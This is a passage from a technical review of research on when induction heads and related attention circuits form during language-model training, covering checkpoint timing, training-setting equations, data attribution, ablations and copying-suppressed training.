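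In the companion paper, Xu also measured behavior alongside the ratio, using a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories mixed with passages that state a secret code and later prompt the model to repeat it. In the training run that Xu studied most closely, four heads accounted for most of the model's ability to recall the code. At step 400, their ratios were around 2 and the model already gave the right code 5 percent of the time. By step 800, the ratios were around 22. The paper gives the accuracy at step 800 as 50 percent in one place and 98 percent in another, so it is hard to tell whether the ratio rose slightly before the behavior or along with it. The ratio didn't rise long before the behavior, which had started to appear while the ratios were still near their lowest.

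This model doesn't directly test the induction circuit, because the four heads are in the first layer and have no earlier head to read from. They can probably still do the task because the codes come from a fixed list of 512 words, and a head can learn to look for any word on the list. That resembles the cruder copying of one-layer models more than induction. But this model is the only case in the two papers where checkpoints a few hundred steps apart cover both the ratio and the behavior, and it doesn't show the long lead.

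### Early induction heads are often not the final ones

Xu also compared the heads that passed the induction threshold when the circuit first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. The Jaccard overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE. The Pythia figures imply that five heads passed at about 6 billion tokens and three at the end, with two in both groups.

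With so few heads, a single one can change the overlap substantially. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 for selectivity thresholds from 30× to 100×. Each model also comes from a single training run, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance. In OLMo, the overlap was low because the circuit gained heads without losing any. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads stopped doing induction altogether. The selectivities of the two strongest heads in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens later fell from 165× and 156× to 3× and 1×.

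Xu then tested whether the heads that had lost the induction pattern still mattered. All three in Pythia had become attention sinks. Removing them together lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit first appeared, but made no real difference at the end of training. The strongest two in OLMoE had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token that followed it. One of them had an induction selectivity of only 1× by the end, yet removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. Removing a third OLMoE head, which detected duplicates throughout training and never met the criteria for an induction head, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

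Duplicate detection would be the first step in the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, but it isn't part of the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. If larger models use both mechanisms, a study that tracks only previous-token heads and induction heads will miss some of the components.

Because of this turnover, researchers who measure lead times by tracing a finished model's induction heads backward may be following heads that took over induction from earlier ones. L7·H0, one of the three final induction heads in Pythia, was not yet doing induction at 6.3 billion tokens, when the model had at least two strong induction heads. Dating the mechanism by L7·H0 would make it seem to emerge long after the behavior. It is safer to screen every head at every checkpoint and use the strongest, as Olsson and colleagues' curves allow.

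Turnover also fits earlier reports that prefix-matching scores decay after the phase change and that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads. It means a model can keep the ability to do induction while replacing much of the circuit that performs it.

Xu's figures on attention sinks are relevant to another question open since 2022, whether induction heads form at the same time as everything else attention heads learn to do. In OLMo, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until some point between 117 and 264 billion. In OLMoE, induction heads had formed by 20 billion tokens, and sinks reached half only by 419 billion. At least one major change in attention therefore comes much later than induction heads. Several uses of composition between layers could still appear at once, because sinks don't obviously depend on it.

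### Previous-token heads in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters, the same kind of model in which Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, with a snapshot saved every 10 steps. Most of the analysis used snapshots 100 steps apart, or about 10 million tokens. The small-model checkpoints from 2022 were about five times as far apart.

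They divided training into stages without looking at attention heads at all. Instead they estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways there are to change a model's weights slightly without making its loss worse. The estimate at weights $w^*$ is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and the average is over weights $w$ sampled near $w^*$, with low-loss weights more likely. A low value means that nearby weights do almost as well. Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing, and then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

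| Stage | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | Learns common short sequences; starts using position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | Induction heads develop; in-context learning score improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 | No significant change found |

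Two heads in the first layer attend more and more to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. The prefix-matching scores of two heads in the second layer rise during LM4, and so does the in-context learning score. LM4 starts 2,000 steps after LM3 does, which is about 200 million tokens, or 4 percent of the run.

As the collapsed-lead reading predicts, a part that the circuit needs begins to strengthen shortly before the finished induction heads and the behavior appear together. Such a short lead would have been easy to miss in 2022, because 200 million tokens would cover only about four checkpoints in the small models and would usually fall between two checkpoints in the full-scale models.

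The 2,000 steps separate two stages, though, not two heads. Hoogland and colleagues don't report when each score crossed a threshold. Previous-token attention began rising in some first-layer heads during LM2, which would make the lead longer, but it kept rising in LM4, so a high threshold could make the lead shorter. The stage boundaries also depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how they space the checkpoints. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) puts the ends of LM3 and LM4 at 9,000 and 17,500 steps in the same model, each 500 steps later than the original figures.

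*Embryology of a Language Model* otherwise gives the same account. Counting from zero, it names heads 1 and 4 in the first layer as the previous-token heads and heads 6 and 7 in the second as the induction heads. It says the induction circuit forms during LM3 and LM4. It takes both the model and the identity of these heads from Hoogland and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence of the order.

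Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five runs that they trained with different starting weights and data order. This is some evidence that the heads formed in the same order each time, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers also say that their interpretation of the stages is specific to the runs they analyzed.

Their appendix defines the prefix-matching score as attention from the second copy of a token to the first copy, when it should be attention to the token after the first copy. Taken literally, this would measure duplicate detection. The wording is probably a slip, since they say they are following Olsson and colleagues, and later work on the same model identifies the same two heads as induction heads using Elhage and colleagues' criteria.

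### An even earlier trace, and what the early parts are for

The earliest sign of the circuit in this model is in its weights. Hoogland and colleagues computed a K-composition score for pairs of heads, which measures how far the later head's keys depend on what the earlier head writes:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert}.$$

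$W_{QK}$ is the part of a head's weights that determines where it attends, and $W_{OV}$ is the part that determines what it writes. The score began to rise during LM2 for the heads that later formed the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change.

That conclusion is too strong as worded, because they report that the same stage also brought more previous-token attention in some heads and better predictions of common sequences. They can say only that the two layers were becoming connected before the second-layer heads did any induction. They also knew which heads to look at because they had seen how training ended, so this result is weaker than a prediction made in advance.

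It isn't clear that the connection was for induction, either. A previous-token head has other uses, such as predicting the last token of a common three-token sequence, which requires knowing the previous token as well as the current one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They found that at step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple common sequences. They also note that the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model around LM3, before the induction heads are in place.

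A defender of the counterexample reading could therefore argue that previous-token heads are generic structure, like the copying heads in one-layer models, and that the induction mechanism begins only when the second-layer heads start matching.

A previous-token head should still count as internal structure even if it has a second use, because the later matching can't work without it. Few parts of any circuit would count if a second use ruled them out.

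Two comparisons in larger models give later dates for previous-token heads than for induction heads, but neither shows when the first working previous-token head formed, and the circuit may need only one. In OLMo, Xu finds three induction heads by 23 billion tokens but 30 previous-token heads only by 117 billion. In the 124-million-parameter model from the companion paper, which has a checkpoint about every 200 steps, the participation ratios of induction heads first passed 15 at step 840 on average, compared with step 1,556 for previous-token heads. The earliest heads of both types passed at step 800, and the averages differ because other previous-token heads kept forming until step 4,600.

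Wang and colleagues report that even in the two-layer model, in-context learning develops at different times for the two induction heads, one of which is partly specialized for computer code. The lead time of an earlier internal signal would therefore be shorter if measured to the formation of the first head rather than the second.

Neither Xu nor Hoogland and colleagues tracked both the circuit's separate parts and copying accuracy through the transition. Hoogland and colleagues measured behavior with the in-context learning score, an average over natural text that may be slow to reflect a weak circuit. The model could have started to copy repeated random tokens late in LM3 or early in LM4, before the score visibly moved. The gap between the previous-token heads appearing and copying starting would then be shorter than the gap between the heads appearing and the score moving. A copying test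 on snapshots saved every 10 steps would show whether this happened.

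## Experiments that shift when induction heads form

If induction heads produce most of the jump in the in-context learning score, making the heads form earlier should move the jump earlier by the same amount, and delaying or preventing the heads should delay or prevent the jump. Researchers have tested this by changing the architecture, the size of each training update and the training text. These experiments test whether the heads and the behavior are causally connected or merely appear at the same time, and some also show whether the interval between the heads forming and the score jumping varies. They can't decide between the two readings by themselves, because the score should move with the heads under either one.

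### Smearing the keys

A standard one-layer model can't do induction because the key at each position describes only the token there. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head has its own trainable number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a weight between 0 and 1. In the Dursley example, the "smeared" key at "D" contains part of the key for "Mrs". If the weight is 0.2, the query from the second "Mrs" has 80 percent of a full match with the key at "D" and 20 percent with the key at the earlier "Mrs", so the head attends mostly to "D". The head still has to learn to match and to copy, but a single number replaces the previous-token head. The proof by Sanford and colleagues no longer applies, because it depends on each key coming from one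 token.

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction is only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model alongside an ordinary control. The one-layer model went through the phase change and gained in-context learning, which its control never did. The two-layer model went through the phase change earlier than its control. They also mention larger models, but present smeared-key results only for one and two layers.

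They measured both the induction heads and the in-context learning score, and report that the two moved together. They show this in plots but don't say when each one crossed a threshold, so the experiment doesn't rule out a short lag between them.

The one-layer result counts against one proposed common cause, which is that the score jumps when a model learns to compose its layers in general. A one-layer model has no layers to compose, yet its score still jumped, so general composition isn't necessary for the jump, at least in a small model. However, smeared keys also let a head look for a particular pair of tokens, so some of the gain may come from richer patterns stored in the weights.

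Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, meaning that a transformer that can do induction and little else still gets the improvement. This doesn't show what a 40-layer model relies on, so they rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

The two-layer result fits the collapsed-lead reading, which predicts that a model given one part of the circuit will learn the rest sooner. It suggests that induction heads form later in an ordinary model partly because the model also has to learn the previous-token part. But it doesn't show that this part normally forms first. Even if all the parts normally formed together, a model with less to learn could complete the circuit sooner.

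### Predicting the date from the training settings

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider kept the usual architecture and varied the amount of text per training update. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also included larger models of their own and six Pythia models. They estimated when induction heads formed by fitting three straight segments to each curve of the best prefix-matching score and taking the first bend, where the score starts to climb.

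For the Pythia models, which use 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the equation they fitted for the number of updates $U$ gives

$$\ln U = 13.263 - 0.3689\ln 1024 - 0.6155\ln 2048 \approx 6.01,$$

so $U$ is about 409 updates. At 2.1 million tokens per update, this puts the start of the heads at 0.86 billion tokens. That is consistent with Xu's measurements, which show a strong induction head in Pythia 1B by 2.1 billion tokens.

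With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. When the batch size doubles, the model sees 55 percent more tokens before the heads begin to form.

Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed in models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the equation, its coefficient was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.063. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed formation times, measured in tokens. Both token counts have batch size times context size as a factor, so they would correlate strongly even if the equation predicted updates poorly. In their tests on held-out models, which are more informative, the equation explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates.

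The equation works less well at the edges of the data. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the number of updates before the heads formed by only about 16 percent, averaged over three random seeds, while the equation predicts 40 percent. For the 2022 small models, which used batches of about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, it predicts that the heads form at 0.4 billion tokens, but the phase change began at about 1 billion. Those models had longer contexts than any used to fit the equation, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that very long contexts may delay the heads by making the right token harder to find. The slow increase in the learning rate may also have contributed.

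Size does seem to matter in very small models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained the four smallest Pythia models, saving checkpoints more often than in the public versions. In the 14-million-parameter model, induction heads formed between steps 1,200 and 2,000, about three times as late as the equation predicts. The 160-million-parameter model had strong induction heads by step 800. The three smallest models all have six layers, and the heads formed sooner in the wider ones, so the difference may come from the width of the residual stream. The equation could easily fail to capture this effect, because the two smallest models are narrower than any used to fit it.

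### Whether copying keeps pace with the heads

Aoyama and colleagues measured how well each model copies a repeated random sequence, not its in-context learning score. They used two measures: accuracy, which is how often the correct token is the model's first choice, and mean rank, which is the correct token's average place when the model orders its whole vocabulary by probability. They fitted an equation of the same form to each measure, so we can calculate when each should start to improve.

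| Batch size | Context size | Heads (updates) | Mean rank (updates) | Accuracy (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,400 | 9,000 | 48,100 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,400 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 1,230 | 2,680 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 410 | 320 | 450 |

Accuracy always improves after the heads form, but the lag shrinks from more than fourfold with the smallest updates to about 10 percent with the largest. Mean rank starts to improve at about the same time as the heads form, and sometimes slightly before. In the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves, this difference in timing is smaller than the gap between checkpoints.

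Much of the lag therefore comes from the choice of measure, since accuracy improves only when the correct token ranks first. With a batch size of 512, the model seemed not to have learned copying when judged by accuracy, although mean rank improved abruptly. Aoyama and colleagues write that better copying "always follows" the formation of induction heads, but their fits support this for accuracy and not for mean rank.

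Mean rank has the opposite weakness, because it can improve without induction. The test sequences contain at most 50 different tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A model that raised the probability of every token in the context, in no particular order, would lower the mean rank to about 25. One-layer models can do something like this, so an early improvement in mean rank may partly reflect crude copying.

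In the fits, doubling the batch size brings the formation of the heads forward by 23 percent in updates, the change in mean rank by 29 percent and the change in accuracy by 34 percent. The difference between the heads and mean rank is within the uncertainty of the fits, but the difference between the heads and accuracy is probably real. These results test shared timing better than the 2022 records do, because the settings vary so widely. But the agreement is less surprising than it would be for the in-context learning score, because the definition of an induction head already includes copying random tokens.

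### How much repetition the training text needs

Induction does not help a model predict text without repetition. Aoyama and colleagues first tested the effect of repetition with natural text cut into 64-token pieces, varying the proportion of pieces that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made induction heads strengthen faster once they had started to form, but had no clear effect on when they started.

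They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 0.5.

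To vary the two separately, they trained 60 small models on artificial text. They drew the tokens from the pair statistics of real web text, but fixed the frequency $f$ and reliability $r$ in the second half of each sequence. The fitted boundary, at which the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5, is

$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

The same continuation has to follow a repeated token about 20 percent of the time if half the tokens are repeats, 37 percent if one in ten is, and 89 percent if one in a hundred is.

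Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. Heads formed during training on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because, at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the previous continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

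These numbers don't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 17 percent of tokens are repeats and the average reliability is 7 percent. Induction heads formed in models trained on that text, even though the boundary would require a reliability of about 30 percent. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven, while the artificial text gives every token the same chance of repeating. Names and stock phrases repeat reliably while common words don't, and a head can learn from the reliable cases.

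Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on a set of artificial texts in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetition. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, no head reached a high prefix-matching score. Some of these models nevertheless copied repeated sequences well and had heads that raised the logit of the correct token. The researchers can't explain this and suggest that there may be another mechanism. Near the boundary, they found models with strong induction heads but low copying accuracy. Both results come from the end of training, so they show that high prefix-matching scores and accurate copying can occur separately, but not which emerges first or by how much.

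### Removing and duplicating influential text

Chen and colleagues tried to identify the individual pieces of training text that build an induction head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample $z$, their score is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $f$ measures how much the chosen head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, and $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample $z$. The gradients $\nabla$ are taken only with respect to the head's weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. A sample scores highly if learning to predict it better would also make the head better at induction.

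For the smallest model, all 1,024,000 samples from training steps 1,000 to 1,999 were scored for influence. The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive and included XML, code, LaTeX, database rows and repeated gibberish. The top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

The scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining the four models with the original settings and data order. In some runs, they kept the model from learning from the top samples, which made up at most about a tenth of those in the window. In others, they inserted extra copies of the top samples, such as 100,000 samples at step 900 for the smallest model. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. The head scores eventually reached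 similar levels in all the runs, so the selected text mainly changed the timing.

Inserting the samples that the method selected had more effect than inserting control samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for general subject area and predictability. This suggests that the method finds more than repetition. The selected samples also worked better than samples chosen only for improving the head's attention pattern, without considering its output. The useful text seems to train matching and copying together.

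Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning on Wikipedia articles. Their score compares loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, so it includes early gains that the usual score omits. The score improved later when they delayed the formation of induction heads, and sooner when they made the heads form earlier. They describe the shifts as concurrent and don't measure a lag.

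They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else could be responsible. The caution is justified because they changed the text, not the heads. Repetitive text could also train other parts of the model that use context, and a control with random samples can't rule that out. It helps that they tested the score on Wikipedia, which looks nothing like most of the influential samples. A stronger test would be to remove the heads from the retrained models and check whether the gain in the score disappeared. They did something similar for simple copying, measuring how much the correct token's logit fell when they removed the main head. This drop grew in the same interval as the head's prefix-matching score and shifted in the same way.

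### A sudden change from steady data

Chen and colleagues found no sign that induction heads form suddenly because the model meets some especially useful text at that point. The influential samples were spread evenly over the training steps they examined. When they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000, all three sets worked better than random text. The heads continued to strengthen even when the model learned from only 5 percent of the samples.

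Language models usually train on shuffled text, so we'd expect an even spread. An even spread also means the abruptness has to come from the state of the model. Chen and colleagues propose that progress accumulates steadily until the model has seen enough tokens, and then the heads form quickly. Influential text gets the model to that point sooner because each sample contributes more.

If that is right, something inside the model must be changing before the prefix-matching score rises, which would favor the collapsed-lead reading. But they infer the accumulation from the data and don't identify an internal quantity that grows during the wait. All the replacement samples also come from a span of about 1,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that text from much later in training would work equally well.

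The windows chosen for each kind of head give a more specific hint. In all four models, the window used for the same analysis of previous-token heads closes before the window for induction heads.

| Parameters (millions) | Previous-token window ends (step) | Induction window ends (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,199 | 1,999 |
| 31 | 1,099 | 1,199 |
| 70 | 899 | 999 |
| 160 | 699 | 799 |

In three of the models the difference is 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens, which is close to the lead that Hoogland and colleagues found in their two-layer model. In the smallest model it is 800 steps. But Chen and colleagues chose these windows to decide which text to analyze and rounded them to the nearest 100 steps. The two kinds of head also have different scores, so the ends of the windows don't mark equivalent points in their development. Chen and colleagues' method also counts only a sample's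 direct effect on the chosen head's own weights, so it leaves out any help that text gives an induction head by first strengthening a previous-token head.

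## Ablation tests of how much in-context learning the heads carry

The collapsed-lead reading assumes that one circuit produces most in-context learning. Ablation tests this assumption more directly than changing the architecture or the training text does, because researchers remove particular heads from a trained model and measure what it can no longer do.

### Removing one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one attention head at a time at every checkpoint. They first recorded where each head attended in the intact model, then ran the model again with one head's output set to zero and every other head forced to attend where it had before. This isolates what a head adds to the output. But because attention is fixed, the induction head keeps its matching pattern even when the previous-token head is removed, so the method does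 not measure the previous-token head's contribution to the circuit.

In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation suits these models well because their logits are close to a sum of separate contributions from the heads and the current token, and the current token's contribution doesn't depend on earlier text.

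Removing most of the other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of text or the context. Damaging that knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

For small models with MLP layers, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats the ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer simply because that layer was trained with the head's output present. A mechanism that uses two heads may also keep working with one, so neither looks important when removed alone. Some results remain unexplained, including one induction head in the six-layer model whose removal changed the score in the opposite direction from usual.

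*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head from the smallest Pythia model lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. An MLP block is much larger than a head, so removing it may do more general damage. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute copying to attention alone.

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing a model a thousand times larger would take about ten thousand times as much compute.

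### Scoring induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads from larger models to test whether few-shot learning depends more on induction heads or on function-vector heads. They used 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and measured both few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score.

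Their induction score is a form of the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens that each appear twice. They don't test for copying separately.

The function-vector score measures whether a head's output can tell the model which task to do. Suppose the task is to name the capital of a country. Yin and Steinhardt average the head's output over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that countries appear with the wrong capitals, and replace the head's output with the average from the correct prompts. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

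$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a$ is its average over correct prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads as the top 2 percent of heads by induction score, and function-vector heads as the top 2 percent by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was between 5 and 15 percent. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as highly on the function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some that encode the task.

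To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ran a version in which they removed either induction heads, except those in the top 2 percent for function vectors, or function-vector heads, except those in the top 2 percent for induction. They replaced each removed head's output with its average across tasks, which disturbs the rest of the model less than setting it to zero. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to choose the function-vector heads.

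### What each ablation changed

Without exclusions, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Earlier studies had found the same effect and treated induction heads as the key mechanism. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), for example, Crosbie and Shutova removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters.

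With exclusions, most of that harm disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

The in-context learning score showed a different pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations. But the smallest Pythia model has only 48 heads, so 2 percent is a single head, and removing several at random may damage the model enough to hide the difference.

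These results show that few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score depend on partly different heads. They don't show that induction is irrelevant to few-shot tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt remove induction heads, they keep any head that scores highly on both the induction and function-vector measures, so its contribution is credited to function vectors even if it partly does induction. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because they chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. The function-vector heads were therefore likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy.

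### When function-vector heads appear

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores and few-shot accuracy during the training of seven Pythia models.

| Training step | Tokens (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 2 | Induction scores rise sharply; few-shot accuracy starts to improve |
| About 16,000 | 34 | Function-vector scores start a gradual rise |
| 143,000 | 300 | Training ends, after continued gains in function-vector scores and accuracy |

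Few-shot accuracy therefore begins to improve about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads appear. Something else probably produces the early gains, and induction heads are the obvious candidate. But Yin and Steinhardt report ablations only for finished models, so we don't know which heads few-shot accuracy depended on at step 1,000.

Only eight checkpoints were used for each model. That is enough to separate step 1,000 from step 16,000, but not to show whether induction heads formed shortly before or shortly after few-shot accuracy began to improve.

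Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors, because some function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Alternatively, the heads may come to do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads. But some function-vector heads never have high induction scores, which the first explanation doesn't account for, and removing such heads still lowers few-shot accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the second. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

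### Training a model with copying discouraged

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the context. For example, if "D" has already followed "Mrs", predicting "D" after a later "Mrs" doesn't count toward the loss. The model still reads the second "D" and can use it to predict other tokens.

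The HAPAX study trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, and saved checkpoints every 100 steps. HAPAX left out 31.7 percent of the tokens. The study also trained a control model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random.

HAPAX training removes the reward for copying and also discourages it, because at every position that still counts toward the loss, predicting the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token would be wrong. This affects how we should read several of the results below.

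| Test | Ordinary model (%) | HAPAX model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Picking the first of five listed words | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Average of 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same tasks, when no example has the correct answer | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Putting a verb in the past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Naming a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |

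Except for the copying test, these figures are from the end of training and use five examples per prompt.

### Literal copying

Ordinary models rely heavily on induction heads to copy arbitrary tokens. The randomly masked control copied random tokens correctly 93.5 percent of the time at step 5,000, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the HAPAX model's failure. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80 percent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

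HAPAX did not eliminate copying. By the end of training, the model's copying accuracy was 66 percent below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. Şahin and colleagues think some matching persists because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, and later heads can use their output. To test this, they inserted the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it suggests that some untrained heads match weakly as soon as they receive information about the previous token.

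Copying usually doesn't depend on any one induction head. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on one copying test, while models with a dedicated copying component had only four and copied better. Removing a single head from an ordinary model can therefore make induction look less important than it is.

Copying also does not require the usual attention pattern. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried penalizing prefix matching directly. When they applied the penalty to the training text, the prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied random sequences by attending one position away from the usual place. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, but in a model with 160 million parameters, this led to three times as many induction heads as normal training.

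These workarounds matter for measuring lead time. A model that copies in an unusual way will have a low prefix-matching score, so the behavior could appear to come before the mechanism only because the score didn't detect the mechanism.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept-level ones, which copy the meaning of whole words and help with word-by-word translation. When they removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The case that one kind of circuit is responsible for in-context learning is therefore strongest for exact copying.

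### The in-context learning score

The early jump in the in-context learning score seems to come mostly from copying. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models with different random seeds. In these pairs, the ordinary model's score rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42, while the HAPAX model's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

The worse predictions at the 500th token are probably a side effect of learning to avoid repetition, since later tokens have more preceding text to repeat. The full difference between the two models is therefore larger than the amount induction heads add to the ordinary model's score.

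A better test uses only the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues recalculated its score on texts where copying could not correctly predict either the 50th or the 500th token, and the jump disappeared. This is good evidence that predictable repetition produces the jump, although other improvements could still be hidden. On these tokens, an induction head can only make mistakes like the one over "Mrs Potter". It has more chances to make them at the 500th token than at the 50th, and the extra mistakes could cancel a gain from another use of context.

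Together with the small-model ablations, this supports the collapsed-lead reading's assumption for the jump. The assumption has less support for the final score in large models, where Yin and Steinhardt found less difference between the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads.

### Few-shot tasks

The assumption fails for many few-shot tasks. The HAPAX model did poorly on tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as picking the first of five words, but its average on tasks that call for a new answer was close to the ordinary model's. It beat the ordinary model at forming past tenses and naming capitals. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters each showed the same general pattern, with averages of 25.2 percent for HAPAX and 23.0 percent for ordinary training.

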